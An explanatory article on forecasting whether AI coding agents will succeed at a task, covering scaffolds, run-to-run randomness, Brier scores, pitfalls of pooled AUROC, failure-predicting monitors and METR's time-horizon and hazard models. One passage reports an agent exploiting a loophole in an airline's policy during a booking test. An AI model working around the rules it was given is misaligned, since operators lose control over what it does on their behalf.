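# Predicting whether an AI agent will succeed at a task before handing it over

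## What is being predicted

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as opening files, running commands or clicking through websites, until it judges a job finished. Agents often return work that is wrong, so anyone using one has reason to estimate, before handing over a particular job, the chance that the agent will do it correctly.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who has a bug report about an error in an authentication service. Before she passes it to a coding agent, she asks how likely the agent is to fix it. A second agent, which can read the code but cannot run or change it, puts the chance at 72%. The coding agent then does the work, and its patch fails. This one failure can't settle whether 72% was a bad forecast, because a 72% forecast allows for 28 failures in a hundred.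 Whether it was bad depends on what the number refers to.

The prediction is about an agent, which is a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the coding model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of 500 bug-fixing tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% of the same tasks in another. A track record that names only the model is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in either scaffold.

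The number also refers to a task, a piece of work with a defined starting point and a success criterion. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the usual pattern for bug fixing by turning real issues from 12 Python projects into a benchmark, a fixed collection of test tasks. The agent gets the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the project's code (438,000 lines on average), and must return a patch, a file of edits. The human fixes change about 33 lines. A patch succeeds if it applies cleanly and every associated test passes. At least one of those tests failed before the human fix, and a median of 51 more check that nothing else broke.

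A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Whether a run succeeds depends on the criterion, which may not match what the person wanted. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The user got a better result, but the agent failed the test as written. Similarly, our engineer may care whether the fix is readable, which a forecast about passing tests doesn't cover. A forecast therefore applies to one agent, one task and one criterion, and changing any of them requires a new forecast.

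### Ability, difficulty and chance

Some agents do better than others on all kinds of tasks, and some tasks are too hard for most agents. Researchers call the first difference ability and the second difficulty. The terms come from educational testing, where Georg Rasch and Frederic Lord developed models of how test-takers of varying ability answer questions of varying difficulty. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applies those models to coding agents, using a formula that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into the probability that an agent will succeed.

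Two agents of equal overall ability can still solve different tasks. In one setting of the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and a smaller specialised model solved 91, yet Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that the smaller model did. Some of that mismatch may reflect different strengths and some may be luck. Telling them apart requires running each agent on the same tasks more than once.

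Repeated runs with everything held fixed show that luck has a large effect on whether an agent succeeds. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Across 500 tasks with ten attempts each, one model had both successes and failures on 40.6% of the tasks, and another on 34.8%.

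These shares depend on the number of runs per task. An agent that succeeds at a task with probability $q$ will show both success and failure within $r$ runs with probability $1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$. For $q = 0.9$, that is 27% after three runs and 65% after ten. An agent that has solved a task three times out of three may well fail it sometimes.

Some of the randomness is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how freely a model samples its next word. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable word. Runs still differ, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared two runs at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks passed in one and failed in the other. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such split. Two runs on a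 Django issue matched for 93 tokens (pieces of words), and then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked inside a single file and inserted code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Newer models still get different results when they repeat the same task. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on the logic of computer games, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 62.5% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 27.8% all three times. Results also vary outside coding. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

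An agent's average success rate is much steadier than its result on any one task, since luck on one task tends to cancel luck on the next. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of an early coding agent over a whole benchmark. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, although the agent solved 32.7% of them at least once across the six runs. The average success rate over a set of tasks is the agent's base rate, and it is the natural forecast for someone who knows nothing about the particular task. The three agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested on 100 difficult coding tasks had base rates of 35%, 27% and 22%. The same agents would have higher base rates on easier tasks.

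### The limit that chance sets

A forecaster is trying to predict the success probability, which is the share of repeated runs in which the agent would complete the task. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of target for question answering in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which much of the later research on self-prediction builds on. They had a model answer each question 30 times, treated the fraction of correct answers as the true success probability, and trained the model to predict that fraction from the question alone. Running an agent 30 times on every task is expensive, but fewer runs give only a rough estimate. For example, seven successes in ten runs give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

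Suppose, though, that the forecaster somehow knows the success probability to be exactly 0.7. The best forecast is then 0.7, and the agent will still fail in 30% of runs. The Brier score shows what this costs. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, averaged over forecasts; lower is better. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is

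$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero when $f = p$. The forecaster cannot reduce the second term, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 when $p = 0.7$. A forecaster who predicts certain success will be right in 70% of runs but will have an expected score of 0.30, which is worse. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule when reporting the probability honestly gives the best expected result.

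The floor is highest, at 0.25, for a task the agent has an even chance of completing, and falls to 0.09 when the probability of success is 0.9 or 0.1. It also measures the agent's inconsistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the consistency of outcomes on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, which equals $1 - 4p(1-p)$, or one minus four times the floor. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task and found low outcome consistency throughout. A substantial part of the error in forecasts made before the run will therefore remain on those tasks unless the agents become more consistent.

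### Ranking well and being calibrated

A forecaster can be good in two different ways, and an invented example shows the difference. An agent attempts six tasks once each and completes three, and three people forecast the results beforehand. The first gives every task the base rate, 0.50. The second makes optimistic forecasts. The third sorts the tasks into a more likely group and a less likely group.

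| Task | Outcome | Base rate | Optimist | Sorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an error message | success | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2/3 |
| Add a missing check | success | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2/3 |
| Rename a setting everywhere | failure | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2/3 |
| Repair date parsing | success | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1/3 |
| Find an intermittent crash | failure | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| Rewrite the login flow | failure | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1/3 |
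| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.222 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well forecasts rank successes above failures. It is the fraction of success-failure pairs, nine in this example, in which the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. The optimist gave all three successes higher forecasts than all three failures, so it scores a perfect 1.0. Forecasting the base rate for every task makes every pair a tie, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

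Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of tasks given a 70% chance of success should succeed. The optimist is badly calibrated, with an average forecast of 0.825 for tasks of which half succeeded. Expected calibration error measures this mismatch by sorting forecasts into bins, taking the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The table uses two bins, split at 0.5. With a separate bin for each distinct forecast, the optimist's error would rise from 0.325 to 0.425. Six tasks are far too few to judge anyone's calibration in practice.

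The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which of the six tasks to hand over. The optimist would be very useful for that decision but has the worst Brier score of the three, because the score depends on calibration as well as ranking. The sorter ranks the tasks less well than the optimist but has the best Brier score.

Real forecasts can also rank questions well while giving inaccurate probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions to predict whether it would know an answer, then tested it on arithmetic. The AUROC was 0.928, but the Brier score was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of one half would get. Adding arithmetic and other kinds of question to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042, so the added training mostly corrected the probabilities rather than the ranking.

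Kaddour and colleagues found the reverse when they also collected forecasts after the run, from an agent reviewing the finished patch. For GPT-5.2-Codex, these forecasts had a calibration error of 0.42. Platt scaling, which uses known outcomes to fit a curve that converts raw forecasts into probabilities, reduced the error to 0.01. But the AUROC of the original forecasts was 0.58, and rescaling can't raise it if the forecasts stay in the same order. Calibration is easy to correct with enough past results, but improving the ranking requires new information about the tasks.

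Chance also limits AUROC. Someone who knew the exact success rates of the two Django tasks, nine in ten and one in ten, would score at most 0.90 over all 20 runs pooled together. Over the runs of either task alone, they would score 0.5.

### What the forecaster can see

Kaddour and colleagues define the forecast as the probability that the agent succeeds at the task given the information available at that moment, so two people with different information can give different forecasts for the same task and both be well calibrated. If the engineer knows only that her bug resembles those 100 difficult tasks and that her agent is the one with the 35% base rate, she should forecast 35%. If she then reads the bug report and finds that it explains the cause, she has grounds to raise her forecast.

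Before the run, the person handing over the task has its text, the repository with its history, and whatever results exist for this agent or others on earlier tasks. Kaddour and colleagues gave their advance forecaster the issue and read-only access to the code, but didn't let it run anything, so it couldn't start on the fix to see whether it worked. Anything the person attaches to help the agent is part of the task and can change the probability of success. In the question-answering work, a model's predicted chance of knowing which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question.

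The engineer doesn't have the correct solution, the tests that will judge the patch, or the agent's trajectory, which is the record of what it does during the run. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on a software-repair agent, describes SWE-bench's test suite as hidden because the agent must work from the issue. Some of the predictors that Ge and colleagues built use the reference solution and the tests along with the issue. This suits their purpose, since a benchmark designer has both and wants to know how hard a new task will be. An engineer with an open bug has neither, so the accuracy of those predictors doesn't show how well she can forecast.

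## How to read a reported accuracy figure

Most published figures for forecasts of agent success are AUROCs, which come from comparing successful runs with failed ones in pairs. The two runs in a pair may differ in agent, task, or both, or they may be the same agent's attempts at the same task. A single AUROC usually mixes all these kinds of pairs.

An engineer who wants to know which bugs her coding agent will fix cares about pairs with the same agent and different tasks. Someone deciding which agent to buy cares about pairs with different agents and the same task. Someone deciding whether to stop a run in progress cares about pairs with the same agent and the same task.

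A predictor can be excellent at one of these comparisons and useless at another. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, used public runs of seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks. Each model tried each issue once, in the same scaffold. The table gives AUROCs for the 2,840 runs that were still running after 20 steps.

| Basis of the score | All pairs | Same issue, different models |
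|---|---|---|
| Share of 16 other models that failed the issue | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| The model's failure rate on other issues | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| Text of the run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 |

The difficulty score does very well over all pairs of runs, but no better than guessing when both runs are on the same issue, because they get the same score. The model's track record does well only on pairs from the same issue, so it has little effect on the overall figure, where 99.66% of the pairs compare different issues.

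The text classifier in the bottom row was meant to detect runs that were going wrong. Shi and Assunção never gave it the model's name, but it seems to have detected signs of which model was running. When the weaker model solved an issue that the stronger one failed, the classifier rated the weaker model's run as more likely to succeed only 42% of the time.

The choice of comparison can reverse a finding. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Hard tasks produce long runs whether or not the agent succeeds, so a long run may mostly indicate a hard task.

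### Two Django tasks, a hundred pairs

The earlier Django example, in which an agent solved one task in nine of ten runs and another in only one, shows how the mixing works. Suppose a predictor forecasts 0.9 for every run of the easy task and 0.1 for every run of the hard one. There are ten successes and ten failures, which makes 100 pairs:

- 81 pairs match a success on the easy task with a failure on the hard one, and the predictor gets them all right.
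- One pair matches the hard task's only success with the easy task's only failure, and the predictor gets it wrong.
- 18 pairs, nine from each task, match two runs of the same task. The forecasts tie, so each pair counts as half.

The pooled AUROC over all 20 runs is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.900, while the within-task AUROC is 0.500 for each task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, who devised the example, write the pooled figure as a weighted average:

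$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and the same task, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over all the other pairs. In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or about 0.99.

The weight $w$ shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows, because the runs of a new task form pairs with the runs of every other task but only a few pairs among themselves. With 250 tasks like the easy one and 250 like the hard one, at ten runs each, there would be 6.25 million pairs, and only 4,500 of them would match two runs of the same task. The pooled AUROC would still be 0.90. A predictor that ordered all 4,500 same-task pairs correctly, but did no better on the rest, would raise it by less than 0.0004.

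Real collections of runs look much like this. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed four:

- 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on 3,591 coding tasks
- 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B on 6,306 coding tasks
- 6,834 runs by 17 models on 134 tasks from ten domains
- ten runs by each of two smaller open models on 500 SWE-bench tasks

In more than 99.93% of the pairs, the two runs came from different combinations of agent and task. For the Llama runs, the researchers built a difficulty oracle, which scored each run by how often the same model failed the same task. No forecaster would have those outcomes. The oracle's pooled AUROC was 0.945, and its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500.

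The 0.945 is encouraging for someone choosing which tasks to hand over, because it shows how much she would gain from knowing how hard each task is for her agent. But she would have to estimate that difficulty beforehand, and a simple predictor using just the issue's text and the repository's name had a pooled AUROC of only 0.598 on the Llama runs and 0.616 on the Qwen runs.

A figure pooled across several models could also partly reflect differences between the models. These differences mattered little in the 17-model collection. Predictions from the benchmark's domain and difficulty labels had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 for predictions from the model's identity and 0.845 for predictions from both.

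Many benchmarks record only one run per agent and task, so $w$ is zero. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a pooled AUROC alone cannot then show that a predictor has detected anything about the run. He tested this on a public set of 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts at each. He rebuilt a published kind of probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and applied it after the first four tokens of each attempt. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but the within-problem AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare.

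*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a milder case. One measure of a model's certainty had an AUROC of 0.801 on pairs from different questions but 0.583 on pairs from the same question. A reader who saw only the pooled figure of 0.799 would miss the weaker result.

### Programs that watch a run

Much of this research concerns monitors, programs that read an agent's in-progress run and predict whether it will fail. Their reported AUROCs are often between 0.85 and 0.94, so it might seem that the engineer should skip the advance forecast, start the agent and let a monitor stop the runs it predicts will fail.

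The within-task figures are much lower. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested their own classifiers, probes of the model's activations, and monitors that other groups had published. Early in a run, the within-task AUROCs were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. One published monitor, Automata, had a reported AUROC of 0.799 on complete SWE-agent runs. The researchers' reconstruction scored a similar 0.806, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507.

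Some published tests also give the monitor information it wouldn't have in use. For example, a test might apply the monitor a quarter of the way through each run, but nobody knows where that point is until the run ends. Automata scored 0.630 at that point and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

Monitors predict better after seeing more of a run, at least with weaker agents. Among Llama runs of ten or more turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On the Qwen runs, it was still about 0.50 after twenty turns. In the 17-model collection, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

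The start of a run may still contain some warning of failure. For one of the models with ten runs per task, the data could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more for the activation probes, but not one of 0.53. But the high pooled figures seem to come mostly from recognising hard tasks, which the engineer can try to do before she starts the agent.

### When every task gets the same forecast

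Pooling runs from different agents can give a high AUROC to a forecast that contains no information about the tasks. If one agent solves 80% of a set of tasks and another solves 20%, a forecaster that predicts each agent's average for all its runs gets a pooled AUROC of 0.80. But an engineer who has only the better agent gets a forecast of 80% for every task, so the AUROC for her is 0.50.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, found the same effect in real data covering 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents. They fitted an ability-and-difficulty model of the kind that Ge and colleagues used, with an ability $\theta_a$ for each agent $a$ and a difficulty $\beta_t$ for each task $t$. To test a set of predicted difficulties $\hat\beta_t$, they kept the fitted abilities and ranked runs by $\theta_a - \hat\beta_t$. If agent $a$ succeeded at task $t$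 and agent $a'$ failed at task $t'$, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\theta_a - \hat\beta_t > \theta_{a'} - \hat\beta_{t'}).$$

When every task has the same predicted difficulty, the difficulties cancel and leave $P(\theta_a > \theta_{a'})$, the chance that the agent that succeeded has higher ability than the agent that failed. In these data, that chance was 0.715. With only one agent, the abilities cancel instead, so predicting the same difficulty for every task gives 0.5.

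Krsteski and Meyer compared four ways of assigning difficulties.

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUROC | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its fitted difficulty | 0.937 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Its benchmark's average | 0.806 | 0.519 | 0.000 |
| The same value for all tasks | 0.715 | undefined | 0.000 |
| Fitted difficulties, shuffled at random | 0.610 | −0.011 | 0.500 |

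The 0.937 is a ceiling for this kind of model because the difficulties were fitted to the same outcomes that the test uses. A predictor that used only the average difficulty of each benchmark scored a respectable 0.806, even though it couldn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Even a predictor with shuffled difficulties scored above 0.5, because the agents' abilities were still correct.

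The score of a constant forecast depends on how much the agents vary in ability. The 497 agents used models released between 2023 and 2026, so some were far more capable than others. Shi and Assunção's seven models were more similar, and differences in ability explained only 2.5% of the variation in outcomes. In a larger set of 23 models, such differences explained about 10%.

The other two measures in the table don't involve agents. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of tasks by predicted difficulty agrees with their order by fitted difficulty. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It can mislead when a test pools several benchmarks. The benchmark average scored 0.519 only because some benchmarks are harder than others. Krsteski and Meyer therefore rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark for their later tests, which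 removes differences between benchmark averages.

Within-benchmark pairwise accuracy is the share of task pairs from the same benchmark that the predictor puts in the right order. It is the closest of the three measures to what the engineer does with her backlog. Guessing gives 0.5. A tie counts as a mistake, so the benchmark average and the constant both score zero.

Neither measure is enough for her to judge whether her agent will succeed. The fitted difficulty of a task is the same for all agents, so a predictor could match it perfectly and still fail to identify tasks that are unusually hard for her agent. As with AUROC, a correct ranking of tasks also doesn't give her the probability of success on each one.

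### A checklist

Ge and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.841 for their best predictor on SWE-bench Verified. This is a good example for practising five questions that are worth asking about any reported figure.

1. Which runs did the researchers pool? Ge and colleagues pooled many agents and many tasks, so part of the 0.841 comes from telling strong agents from weak ones. Someone with one agent should look for an AUROC calculated separately for each agent.

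2. What does a trivial baseline score? Forecasting each agent's average success rate for every task gave 0.718, so that is the number to compare with 0.841. The right baseline depends on the test. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state its confidence at every step, and the AUROCs in three simulated environments were 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. A baseline that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the trained confidence in two of the three.

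3. Did the researchers hold out tasks or whole benchmarks? On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Ge and colleagues' best predictor scored 0.763 when they fitted it on other tasks from that benchmark. When they fitted it only on other benchmarks, the best score was 0.696. Krsteski and Meyer's rank correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.23 in a similar comparison. Unless the engineer has results from her own repository, the figure for a held-out benchmark is probably the better guide to what she will get.

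4. Did they report calibration? Medical researchers have the same problem with models that predict patients' risks. *Calibration*, an article on such models, cites systematic reviews in which studies assessed calibration far less often than ranking. An AUROC alone can make an improvement look larger than it is. In the 17-model collection, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues started with a predictor based on an agent's other runs of a task and added the full record of the current run. The AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.923, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103.

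5. How wide are the intervals, and what do they cover? Ge and colleagues give 0.841 ± 0.003, but the 0.003 is the spread over 20 random seeds. A different set of tasks or agents could move the figure much more. Bulut's pooled 0.849 had a 95% interval from 0.735 to 0.919, although it came from 1,024 attempts. Intervals can also be too narrow. Hathidara warns that his offline ones understate the uncertainty because they treat the steps of a run as independent, when every step has the same outcome attached.

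Small tests need particular care. For a worthless predictor tested on $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S+F+1}{12\,S\,F}}.$$

If an engineer tests a predictor on 100 past tasks, 35 of which her agent solved, the standard deviation of a worthless predictor's score is 0.06. About one worthless predictor in twenty would score 0.60 or more by chance.

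## Forecasting from how long the task takes a person

Suppose the engineer has no record of how her coding agent does on bugs like hers. She can still guess how long the bug would take a person to fix, and agents generally fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, has published results she can use to turn this guess into a success probability.

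### How METR fits a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method, which works as follows.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had about 170, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and the longest took up to 30 hours. One 56-minute task asks for a script that converts data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples.

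2. Time people on the tasks. The researchers recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average, who knew the field but not the particular project. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers had such times for 148 tasks and estimated the other 21 themselves.

3. Run each agent about eight times on each task and mark every run as a pass or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, a run passes when it reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

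4. Fit a curve for each agent by logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $p$ is the agent's probability of success. The regression fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the agent's passes and failures. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and the slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula is the same as $p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^{\beta})$.

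METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the horizon measures the human labour an agent can replace half the time, and that the agent itself is usually much faster. People often mistake the horizon for how long an agent can work unattended.

### A worked forecast

Take an invented agent with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.8, and a bug that would take a person two hours. The forecast is

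$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (2/12)^{0.8}} = \frac{1}{1.24} \approx 0.81.$$

The engineer can also ask how long a task can be before the chance falls below 80%. Setting $p = 0.8$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta} = 12 \times 0.177 \approx 2.1 \text{ hours}.$$

So an agent with a 12-hour horizon fails about one in five two-hour tasks. The slope in the example is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. METR warns against assuming that users can delegate any task shorter than an agent's horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

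### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR chose the logistic curve because it is a standard tool in psychological testing, and other curves fit the same data about as well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed one with a single parameter:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}.$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with $h$ as the agent's half-life. It follows if the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. Survival analysts call this a constant-hazard model, where the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent must get all of them right. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a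 two-hour task.

For the two-hour bug and the 12-hour horizon, Ord's formula gives 89% instead of 81%. It also puts the 80% horizon at 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about 3.9 hours, which is nearly twice METR's figure.

Ord noticed that people didn't fit the constant-hazard pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be 6%, but it was actually above 20%.

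Hamilton (2026) then refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter $\kappa$ to the constant-hazard model:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

When $\kappa = 1$, this is Ord's formula. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because of these results in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in February 2026.

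The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for the invented agent. All three curves have a 12-hour horizon, and the Weibull curve uses $\kappa = 0.6$.

| | METR's logistic | Constant hazard | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute task | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| 2-hour task | 81% | 89% | 79% |
| 24-hour task | 36% | 25% | 35% |
| 80% horizon | 2.1 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% horizon | 2.3 minutes | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

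The logistic and Weibull curves nearly agree except at high success rates. Hamilton couldn't choose between them from the data because each fitted better for seven models and a combined analysis only slightly favoured the logistic. Their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about four in the table, and Ord put the difference at a factor of 20, so an engineer who needs near-certainty can't get it from any of these curves. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, and almost none of them could be flawed. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

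### One curve, many explanations

In a footnote to the original paper, Ord mentioned a problem with the claim that the hazard falls during a task. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and mixing them produces the same pattern even if the hazard doesn't fall within any single task.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same for all tasks, the rate would be 53% at two hours and 28% at four. The actual averages are 58% and 45%. The hazard seems to fall as tasks get longer, but only because more of the successes on longer tasks come from the tasks with the 16-hour half-life.

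Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows how far this problem goes. In Zhao's model, each task has a hidden difficulty $Z$, and the chance of success on it is

$$p = e^{-Z (t/s)^{k}},$$

where $s$ is a constant. The parameter $k$ describes a single task: the hazard falls during the task if $k$ is below 1, stays constant if $k$ equals 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. METR's curve is the average of $p$ over tasks of each length. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with slope $\beta$ can come from any value of $k$ that is at least as large as $\beta$. With a slope of 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and the average curve would be identical. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The same goes for Hamilton's shapes, which put a lower limit on $k$ but no upper one.

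Running the agent twice on each task does help. If the two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}t/s\right)^k},$$

which is the chance of one success on an equally difficult task that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. The curve for two successes is therefore METR's curve shifted along the time axis, and the size of the shift reveals $k$. For the two-hour bug, where one run succeeds 81% of the time, both runs would succeed 68% of the time if $k = 0.8$, 71% if $k = 1$ and 76% if $k = 2$. When runs of the same task agree more, the tasks must differ more from one another. Those differences flatten the average curve, so the curve for any single task must be steeper.

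Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the estimates suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer release, the same was true for three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the result disappeared for all ten leading models in that release.

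These estimates depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. One is that difficulty is distributed the same way among short and long tasks. Another is that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one. If it isn't, a value of $k$ above 1 may just mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. To find out, researchers would need to lengthen the same task and run it again.

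The engineer can forecast the result of a two-hour task without knowing whether the hazard rises or falls as the task goes on. She would need to know that to judge whether an agent that has worked well for an hour has become less likely to fail, or how adding another hour's work to the same job would affect the result. She can't determine either from METR's curve.

### The average task and this task

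The forecast of 81% is an average over two-hour tasks. The agent could have an 81% chance of success on each task, or it could always solve 81% of the tasks and never solve the rest. Running each task eight times would easily distinguish these cases, because all eight runs would have the same result on only 18% of tasks in the first case and on every task in the second.

In METR's data, a model usually either succeeds on all its runs of a task or fails on all of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous in this way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's human time. Tasks that take people the same amount of time therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given model.

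This limits how good a forecast from human time can be. If $S$ is the average success rate for tasks of some length, then the expected Brier score of someone who forecasts $S$ for all of them is

$$S(1-S) = \text{average of } p(1-p) + \text{variance of } p.$$

The average of $p(1-p)$ is the error due to chance, and the variance of $p$ is the error from not knowing how hard this particular task is. Zhao's estimates of $k$ for leading models in the newer release are mostly near 2. With $k = 2$, the score of 0.16 for two-hour tasks splits into 0.05 from chance and 0.11 from the differences between tasks. So most of the error would disappear if the engineer knew the agent's success probability on her own bug.

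She could learn a lot from a single trial run. Under the same assumptions, one success at a two-hour task raises the agent's chance of succeeding on a rerun from 81% to 94%, while one failure lowers it to 24%. Simply rerunning a failed task is therefore much less likely to work than she would expect from the original forecast.

Differences between tasks also led to a dispute about METR's 80% horizons. If an agent's chances of success on three tasks of equal length are 99%, 90% and 30%, its average success rate is 73%, well below its chance on the middle task, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calculated 80% horizons both ways. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and 0.8 minutes for the average over all tasks. METR had published a horizon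 of about 15 minutes, so Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten.

Thomas Kwa replied in the comments that METR's curve is closer to the average, because it is fitted to every run on every task, including the hard ones. Moss accepted that METR's figure didn't describe typical tasks, but doubted that it was a true average either. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model that did average over the differences between tasks. His 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because many of METR's human times are rough estimates, and Moss's model treated errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty.

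A typical task does differ from an average over tasks, but the tenfold error looks doubtful. An engineer who knows only how long her bug would take a person to fix needs the average, which METR's curve approximates reasonably well.

### Where human time is a poor guide

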